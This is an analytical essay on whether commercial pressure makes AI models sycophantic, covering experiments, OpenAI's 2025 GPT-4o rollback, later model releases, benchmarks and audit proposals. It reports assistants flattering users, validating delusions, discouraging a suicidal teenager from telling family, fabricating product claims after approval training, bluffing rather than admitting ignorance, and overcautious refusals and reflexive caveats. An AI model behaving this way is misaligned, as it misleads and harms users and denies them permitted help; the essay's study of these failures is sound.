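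The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust and made people slightly less likely to say they would come back, by 0.15 standard deviations for the shorter warning and 0.11 for the longer one. An effect of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would be less willing to return than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 54% of the time. The warnings didn't make people feel less understood.

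The warning labels also did not reliably reduce the influence of the advice. People who saw a label were about as convinced that they had been right, and about as willing to make amends, as people who saw none. The theory that users discount flattery once they expect it does not easily explain this result. Perhaps the participants already expected flattery and learned nothing new from the warning, but then it is unclear why their trust fell. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the advice may influence people by making them feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not change. They also cite older research in which flattery affected people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere.

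Knowing that an assistant is sycophantic therefore seems to change people's opinion of it slightly but its effect on them very little. So a candid provider might win over a few users by telling them about a rival's sycophancy. But the participants had only one assistant to rate, and they might have reacted more strongly to the warning if they could easily have switched to a candid one.

### From a rating to a subscription

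All of these experiments measure preferences that precede a commercial decision. Saying that you would use an assistant again doesn't commit you to doing so, and choosing one to continue a chat about a personal problem differs from choosing one for work, homework and recipes as well. The researchers also paid participants for their time, whereas a provider needs people to return unpaid and preferably to spend money.

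Even the three-week experiment provides little evidence about retention. About 84% of people with an assistant completed all 12 sessions, and those given the challenging version were not significantly more likely to drop out. But participants earned up to $10 extra for finishing, so many would have stayed with an assistant they would have abandoned at home.

Small differences in weekly retention can become large over a year. A candid assistant that keeps 96% of its users each week will have 12% of them after a year, while a flattering rival that keeps 97% will have 21%. A researcher would need about 5,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the one-point difference in a single week, so an experiment with 200 participants could miss it, though a provider with millions of users could find it easily. Small studies that detect no preference for extra sycophancy therefore don't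 show that providers would gain nothing from it.

Users could also come to value candour more over time. A rating collected right after a chat reflects the pleasure of being agreed with, but not the later results of bad advice, such as a coffee van business running out of money. This delayed effect would help a candid provider least on private matters, where people seldom discover that advice was bad and the preference for agreement seems strongest.

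In actual use, Claude is more often sycophantic when people ask for guidance about relationships or spirituality. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't measure whether the people Claude agreed with were more likely to return or subscribe. An A/B test on a live product, such as those OpenAI runs on ChatGPT, can measure whether people return, because the product's users are free to leave.

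## What happened when ChatGPT became more agreeable and then less?

OpenAI ran a live test of this kind in April 2025, and the winning version became an embarrassment within days. OpenAI published a post-mortem a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymous.

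### The April update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A moderate shift in the weights can be enough to reverse what a model learns. Say that the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points below. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If it counts for 60%, flattery leads by 0.2. (The figures are made up.)

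According to the Times, OpenAI's engineers chose which version to release by making many candidates and keeping the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the employees are the only source for the claim about daily returns.

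The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because users had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

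OpenAI finished rolling out the HH update on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and started a full rollback on Monday.

### Why the test and the public disagreed

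OpenAI's explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Compliments that please someone at first may grate after a few days. But this can't be the whole explanation if the employees are right that people in the test were also returning more often. Neither account gives the length of the test, which may have been too short for the novelty to wear off.

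The people who complained may also have differed from the people in the test. Suppose that 60% of users like a new version slightly more and 2% dislike it enough to post about it. The A/B test would show a gain, but with 500 million weekly users, 10 million people would be unhappy enough to complain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, which leaves open what the others thought.

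Posting the answers also let other people see the flattery, and anyone could laugh at the praise for a soggy cereal cafe. The user who asked about the cafe did so to expose the flattery rather than to get advice. Flattery can therefore hurt a provider's reputation even when most people who receive it are content with it.

HH's success in the test is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which extra agreement made an ordinary assistant no more popular. The effect may have been small, with OpenAI having enough users to detect it, or people may have liked the other changes in the update, such as its better use of memory. A Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 supports an explanation based on users' approval. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes the report's finding that GPT-4o did well with people largely because OpenAI had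 trained it on side-by-side choices, which ChatGPT users made millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily in this way had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning.

The rollback shows that OpenAI will withdraw a version that performs better by its own figures if the public embarrassment is great enough. But OpenAI went back only as far as GG, the version from late March, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. GG's flattery was milder than the withdrawn version's, and it remained the default for more than three months, until August, without a comparable protest.

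### Harm that counts as engagement

Some people were having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulation, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis rather than coincided with it.

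Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

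The Times describes people who came back every day, for many hours a day, while ChatGPT confirmed their delusions. These conversations count as successes if a provider measures success by daily users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already struggling may use it more, but either way, heavy use doesn't prove that an assistant is helping.

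An A/B test of ordinary size would probably miss harm this rare, even if the provider looked for it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a new version raised that rate by a fifth, and OpenAI compared 100,000 people using it with 100,000 using the old version. It would expect 84 cases with the new version and 70 with the old, and chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in four. Among 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people showing such signs each week.

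Lawsuits can make a provider pay for some of this harm, and users' relatives can bring them. But the Raine family sued about four months after their son's death, long after OpenAI had chosen its models for the spring. Courts also deal mainly with severe harm. A user is unlikely to sue because an assistant talked him out of apologising to his sister, so liability gives providers a strong reason to protect people in crisis but little reason to stop everyday flattery.

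### GPT-5 and the protest against it

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. According to OpenAI measurements reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Stanford University psychiatrists, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

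GPT-5's release set off what Platformer called the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Three days after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it returned for paying users.

This was a poor test of whether people dislike candour. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and several other models without warning on the same day, so some people lost tools they used at work. Others suspected ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Even those who missed GPT-4o's personality mostly wrote about its warmth, which a candid assistant could also have. The protest was also small, with 10,000 upvotes amounting to about one in 70,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

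In April, vocal users complained that ChatGPT flattered them, and in August others complained that it had turned cold. OpenAI gave in within days both times, so its responses are better evidence of its sensitivity to loud complaints than of what most users want. In April it withdrew the flattering version from everyone, but in August it kept the less sycophantic model as the default and offered the old one to paying users.

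OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model was to say things like "good question" and "great start" more often, and internal tests showed no increase in flattery. That result depends on what the tests counted as flattery. An assistant that calls most questions good is giving some undeserved praise, which the specialists surveyed by Ye and colleagues considered sycophantic. But it may still give candid advice, such as telling the coffee-van owner to keep her job.

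### Code Orange and code red

The clearest evidence that competition pushed OpenAI away from the less validating model is an internal announcement from October 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One of the goals in an attached memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This account comes from four employees who described the messages to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

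Turley's announcement is good evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed. It is weaker evidence that users were leaving because of GPT-5's manner, since the Times gives no figures for departures or the reasons behind them. Engineers could also meet a target for daily users without adding flattery, for example by making answers faster or improving image tools.

The next changes did affect ChatGPT's tone. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as "warmer by default and more conversational". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that the company said it wanted ChatGPT to be "more enjoyable to talk to".

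At the start of December Altman declared a "code red", which Goldman (2025) attributes to Google's release of Gemini 3 and growing competition from other rivals. In his memo he called for better personalisation, speed and reliability, and for ChatGPT to handle a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. He also asked for "better use of user signals". According to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter, these signals include one-click feedback, and an earlier shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The shift had also significantly increased the number of daily users on OpenAI's internal dashboards. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects and could now enjoy the benefits.

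When a rival gained ground, OpenAI returned to the kind of training that had caused trouble in April. This is the part of the episode that best fits a race toward agreeableness. By then, however, the company had safeguards it had lacked in the spring. After the rollback, it had promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It is hard to judge from outside whether the company would keep that promise while pursuing a 5% growth target.

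Google's gains may have had little to do with agreeableness. Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, and Google's new model then beat OpenAI's on important benchmarks. If users were moving to Gemini because it was more capable, or because Google put it in front of them, making ChatGPT warmer did not address their reason for moving.

### What the 0.1% measures

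On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, and that feedback from people who liked its warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI said separately that business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted an agreeable assistant. GPT-4o was no longer the default, and most people never change a default. Free users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid (an invented number), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. The figure also leaves out people who had already left because of GPT-5, and by February the newer models offered some of the warmth that had kept people loyal to GPT-4o. On the other hand, some of those who still used GPT-4o did so for creative work and may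 not have cared whether it agreed with them.

The group was small for a provider of OpenAI's size. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put it at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% refers to weekly users, the group would be nearer 800,000. At $20 a month each, 100,000 subscribers would bring in $24 million a year, very little compared with revenue that later reached $10 billion a quarter. The lawsuits may have been another reason to drop the model, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

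These users were few but determined. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and some people tried to build their own copy through the developer API, where the model was still available. OpenAI decided that this loyal segment didn't need its own product, and tried to satisfy it with warmer default models and personality settings.

### Usage around each change

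OpenAI publishes rounded user numbers for ChatGPT at irregular intervals, but they allow a rough comparison. The figures come from OpenAI, Platformer, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and The Decoder, which cites a CNBC report on an internal message from Altman.

| Date | Default model | Weekly users | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | GPT-4o, after the rollback | 500 million | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | 700 million | Up 40% in about three and a half months |
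| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5, with a warmer tone | 800 million | Up 14% in about three months |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 800 million | No change in the official figure |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2, as GPT-4o is about to go | No new figure | Growing by over 10% a month, according to Altman |

With so few data points from one product, almost any explanation of ChatGPT's growth will fit. Growth was fastest while the sycophantic GG was the default and slowed after the less validating GPT-5 arrived, as one would expect if agreeableness attracts users. But growth also tends to slow as a product runs out of new people to reach, and Gemini was expanding quickly at the same time. The official total didn't change between the autumn and January, even though OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 in between.

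The February figure suggests that OpenAI could lose GPT-4o's admirers and still grow. At 10% a month, a service with 800 million users gains 80 million people a month, at least a hundred times the number who still chose GPT-4o.

### Changes of manner since then

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a less regular pattern than we would expect if competition were steadily making ChatGPT more agreeable, with each new version flattering more than the last. In January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March GPT-5.3 Instant came with fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to send another message.

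OpenAI's removal of the teasers is evidence against the idea that it will keep anything that prolongs a conversation. But it doesn't mean the company stopped caring about personality. Around the same time, TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reported that Altman agreed with a user who called humanity ChatGPT's most distinguishing characteristic.

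In May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default ChatGPT model, with more accurate and more personalised answers and fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). When GPT-6 arrived in October, the most visible change was in how ChatGPT presented its answers, according to Wheatley's *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (2026).

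Descriptions of tone don't show whether the advice became more or less candid. A model that gives fewer caveats might be franker, or might leave out a warning the user needed. Users disagree too. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that the sycophancy is as bad as ever, although the reviewer's five attempts to provoke it suggested otherwise.

### Training models to win an audience

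Too many things changed at once in ChatGPT's history to isolate the effect of training on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied that effect under controlled conditions. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers with sales pitches, voters with campaign statements, or readers with social media posts.

For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on the pitches and each picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers had chosen. In a second method, which produced the results below, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The trained model then competed against the untrained version on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented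 the product.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | What the checker looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
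| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. Nobody had rewarded false claims directly, but the customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win them over at no risk.

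The size of the effect varied widely. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by only about three pitches in 1,024, which is less than the difference between repeated checks of the untrained model. Success and dishonesty often rose together, but not always. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became more honest while winning more readers.

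The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with facts such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18% across models and training methods, but election disinformation did not change on average.

Real people chose the trained Llama model's product description over the untrained one's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate for simulated customers. But they were judging descriptions of things they hadn't bought. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might limit the damage. A simulated customer never receives the product and can't warn anyone else about it, whereas public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH within two days of its full release.

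## Do assistants sold as honest flatter less?

The embarrassment of April 2025 gave providers a reason to advertise their assistants as less flattering. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. When Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, it said training had reduced the model's sycophancy, and it later published a constitution that includes an instruction for Claude not to flatter. In November, Google promised that Gemini 3 would trade "cliché and flattery for genuine insight". Elon Musk had already presented xAI's Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking" in February.

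Musk's promise was mostly about politically awkward facts, and OpenAI's was mostly about manner. An assistant could keep either promise and still tell the coffee-van owner to resign. A provider whose assistant flatters can also make these promises as easily as one whose assistant doesn't.

### What the companies' own tests found

xAI's results fit its slogan badly. Its model cards, the test summaries that a provider publishes with a model, include a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 gave a sycophantic answer 7% of the time. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, the figure was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. xAI also reported that users had preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous version in about 65% of blind comparisons. The two versions differed in many ways, so the extra agreement may not have won those votes, but it didn't stop people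 from liking the new model better.

Anthropic's tests gave mixed results. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in automated tests. But when the new models took over real conversations in which older ones had already gone wrong, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A model can evidently flatter much less in new conversations and still continue flattery already under way.

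GPT-5 scored far better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, and the company's claim has some outside support. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in the chat interface that ordinary users see and found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less. Even updated models, though, still showed substantial sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions.

Companies mostly compare a new model with their own older ones, so a buyer can't learn from these comparisons whether Claude flatters less than Gemini. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes an outside comparison of seven models in which users kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The most resistant model affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models went back and forth between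 accepting and rejecting the same statement. Models can therefore differ greatly in how they handle plain facts, which leaves room for a provider to stand out.

### Every model leans the user's way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* surveys 102 models, and no provider stands out as neutral. The survey uses the paired tasks described earlier and covers all four companies that made the promises above. Each model received 60 opening messages. In one message, the user can share $3 with a stranger and is leaning toward sending a substantial amount. In the paired message, the user is leaning toward sending little or nothing.

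Comparing the twins removes the effect of the facts favouring one side. If an impartial assistant sees three good arguments for sharing and two against, it gives all five to both users. The generous user's leaning then gets 60% of the arguments and the other user's gets 40%, for an average of 50%. An average above 50% means the assistant gave the two users different arguments.

All 102 models scored above 50%, including Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the GPT-5.6 models, which powered leading chat products in September 2026. On average, every model also agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them. Running three models at their highest reasoning setting instead of their lowest changed the share of supporting arguments by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

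The models differed in how sycophantic they were. About three quarters leaned less than the ordinary assistant in the paper's experiment, and all leaned less than the version with extra instructions to build users' confidence. But 60 messages are too few to reliably rank models with similar scores. The scoring also narrows the gaps between models, because 26.9% of the answers contained no recognised argument on either side and counted as an even split.

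A Claude model did the scoring, which could bias the results if it favoured other Claude models. But it had to list arguments rather than judge their quality, and human raters who checked a sample of the experiment's conversations largely agreed with its scoring. A more important limit is that the survey covers only first replies, mostly about economic decisions.

### Approving of what people have done

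Cheng and colleagues tested how often models approve of a user's conduct. They used 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team. None came from xAI, and providers have since released newer models. Their main result was that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean 49% in relative terms or 49 percentage points.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and models did so "48% more". That would put the models at 58% if it means a relative increase, or 87% if it means percentage points. The paper's chart suggests percentage points, because it labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. If so, models approved more than twice as often as people, and the headline understates the gap.

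Models also approved of the poster's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They approved of 47% of statements describing lies, forged signatures and other harmful acts. The 49% figure may be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

The 87% rate counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. On the advice requests, the median model gave about 885 such answers out of 3,027. A model that approved in 87% of those would have explicitly approved in only about a quarter of all its answers. The answers without a clear verdict might have been careful, evasive or neutral, though people often take neutral replies as approval.

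The exchanges were short. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse as a conversation goes on, and called the results "a bit of a floor". Google declined to comment on Gemini's result.

### Growing, shrinking or both

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no significant trend among models released since 2024. The estimate was a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, with a p-value of 0.766, so if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about three times in four. These two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly a fall of 1.8 points a year to a rise of 1.3. The survey is therefore evidence against a rapid shift toward agreeableness on this measure, but a slow drift in either direction could have gone undetected.

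Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reported growth in one kind of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give more praise to things the user likes. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and compared the effect in September 2026 with the original one. By then, 22 findings had "expired", meaning that no more than a fifth of the effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3, including the sycophancy finding, had strengthened.

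The Russian journalist Губайловский covered the study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). The headline is accurate about praise but misleading about the rest of the results. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged.

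The two studies differ mainly in what they measure. Suppose an older model calls an essay "good" if the user likes it and "fair" if the user doesn't, while a newer one calls it "superb" or "fair". The newer model's praise depends more on the user's opinion, as Queen and Zou found. But if both models list three strengths and two weaknesses for the user who likes the essay, and two strengths and three weaknesses for the user who doesn't, the balance of arguments shifts by the same amount in each model, and the 102-model survey would show no trend.

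Their starting points also differ. Queen and Zou measure change from the original publication, which for some findings goes back to late 2022. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* calculates its trend from 2024, and it too finds that the first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones.

The difference between caving in and praising fits the earlier point about checkable answers, since a provider can check a disputed sum but not how much praise an essay deserves. This rests on very few findings, though, and other forms of sycophancy may have changed differently.

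### Admitting ignorance

Candour includes saying "I don't know", and the leading models differ greatly on this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models difficult factual questions and calculates how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. It calls this the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions beyond its knowledge. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

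The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so a model that refused every question would score zero. A model with a low rate can still make about as many errors as one with a high rate. For example, a model that knows 90 answers in 100 and guesses on half of the others gives five wrong answers, while one that knows only 60 and guesses on 11% of the others gives four or five.

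Guessing differs from sycophancy because the user may have no opinion about the answer, but a confident guess can please people as flattery does, and they discover the error only if they check. The results also don't match the companies' advertising. Anthropic promotes honesty more than most of its rivals do, yet its model guessed far more often than Google's. Google's promise for Gemini 3 was about flattery, but its strongest result a year later was on admitting ignorance. A buyer who relied on a general reputation for honesty would have been wrong about at least one of these.

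### When disagreement becomes a habit

Some users now complain of the opposite fault. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats and small corrections even when the plain answer is yes or no. Horn's example is Claude Opus 5.5 rejecting the literal version of a claim and then accepting a weaker one. Horn says this happens constantly and has little to do with whether the claim is true, but considers it less harmful than GPT-4o's flattery.

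Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, complains of needless pushback and "honest notes". Claude refused to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religion, but wrote it without objecting when Grush entered the same prompts in a new chat. Of 168 readers who answered the column's poll, 36% said Claude had become "way too preachy" and 39% reported no problems. Readers with a grievance are more likely to vote, so the poll can't show how common the complaint is. Refusing a request also differs from telling someone an unwelcome truth, though an annoyed customer may not care about the difference.

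Both complaints suggest what might be called imitation candour, disagreement that doesn't depend on whether the user is wrong. An invented example shows why it is hard to spot. Two assistants each respond to 100 claims, of which 30 are false, and both object 31 times:

| Assistant | Objections to the 30 false claims | Objections to the 70 true claims | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
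| Candid | 27 | 4 | 87% |
| Objects at random | 9 | 22 | 29% |

The second assistant fails to dispute 21 false claims and disputes 22 true ones, so users can't rely on its agreement or its objections. Counting only objections would make the two assistants look equally independent.

Tests can also reward stubbornness. A common score is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after the user objects. Some objections are right, so a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly while ignoring good evidence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines what flip rates fail to show, cites research warning that suppressing sycophancy can impair a model's ability to update rationally. A provider that trains hard against the flip rate could therefore end up selling a model that resists valid corrections.

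Providers also have a commercial reason to prefer imitation candour. Justified criticism requires the assistant to know better than the user and risks offending the user about something that matters, while a minor caveat does neither. An assistant could question the coffee-van owner's milk budget, call her plan sound overall and still seem independent-minded.

### What buyers can see

People judge an assistant's honesty partly by whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is a problem for a provider that sells candour, because its product looks least honest to customers when it contradicts them. A flattering assistant can also be advertised as candid and seem to live up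 to the claim.

A determined buyer can do better, for example by submitting one budget with a deliberate mistake and another without one, but she still can't detect small differences between assistants. A tester needs about 1,600 conversations with each assistant to have an 80% chance of telling one that flatters in 9% of conversations from one that does so in 12%. Few people will ever run that many, so most buyers have to rely on someone else's measurements.

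The best-known public measurements reward other things. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and its scale turns a record of wins into a rating gap:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

In the votes described earlier, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of comparisons and lost 19.8%. If agreeableness itself explains that gap, a model that was always slightly more agreeable than an otherwise equal rival would gain about 63 points in the ranking. But the gap may instead reflect accuracy, because users are often right and the agreeable answer is then also the accurate one. Grok 4.1 briefly ranked first in the month xAI published the model's higher sycophancy score.

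Knowledge tests can reward bluffing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). Artificial Analysis publishes an index that deducts one point for a wrong answer, so its threshold is 50%. Deducting three points would raise the threshold to 75%, closer to what someone might want from an assistant that advises on medicines.

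### Would published audits help?

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy tests before a company releases a model. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Romeos increase engagement, harm mental health*, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies in December 2025 about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval.

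Auditors can plant errors in the test cases, so unlike users they know which objections are justified, and they can give every assistant the same cases. Scoring the answers is no longer very difficult. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that three AI models could use its questionnaire to distinguish highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, as human raters had. But people who rated an answer as empathetic also tended to rate it as sycophantic, so a score based on impressions could penalise an assistant that is both kind and candid. Auditors would need to score substance and tone separately.

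They would also have to test the product that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that tests through the developer interface couldn't substitute for tests of the chat product. It also found that behaviour at the same developer endpoint reversed completely within two months, so a certificate issued at launch could be out of date by the next quarter. Long conversations need their own tests, such as the pressure that *SPINE* (2026) applies over many turns. At the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral are measuring how sycophantic leading models are and how people respond to different levels of sycophancy.

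Audits could become unreliable if providers choose and pay their auditors, because a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. The same problem may have distorted credit ratings. Providers could also train their assistants to pass a published test while still flattering users elsewhere. Auditors can limit this by keeping some questions secret, changing them often, and including enough true claims that an assistant can't pass by objecting to everything.

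The warning labels described earlier had little effect, so consumers might not react much even to a good audit, although an audit would also point them to a better alternative. An employer choosing an assistant for thousands of staff has more reason to read the results, and can write a minimum score into the contract. Journalists would read them too. Users' posts embarrassed a provider in April 2025, and a published audit could do the same over flattery too ordinary for anyone to post.

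## Do different customers get different degrees of candour?

A provider could offer different customers different degrees of candour, which a comparison between providers would miss. It could sell a blunt assistant to programmers and a soothing one to everybody else, or let each user choose. The options offered so far mostly change tone, and the clearest differences in substance depend more on the topic of conversation than on the customer.

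### Candid and Friendly

During the protest against GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed "more per-user customization of model personality", 9to5Mac reported. ChatGPT users can now choose personalities including Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI added Candid with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm a month later, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

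OpenAI says a personality affects only ChatGPT's style and tone, but it also says Candid gives honest feedback and "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs". If Candid points out a risk that Friendly leaves out, the two differ in substance, not only in tone. However, OpenAI describes Friendly as bringing up trade-offs and likely outcomes too.

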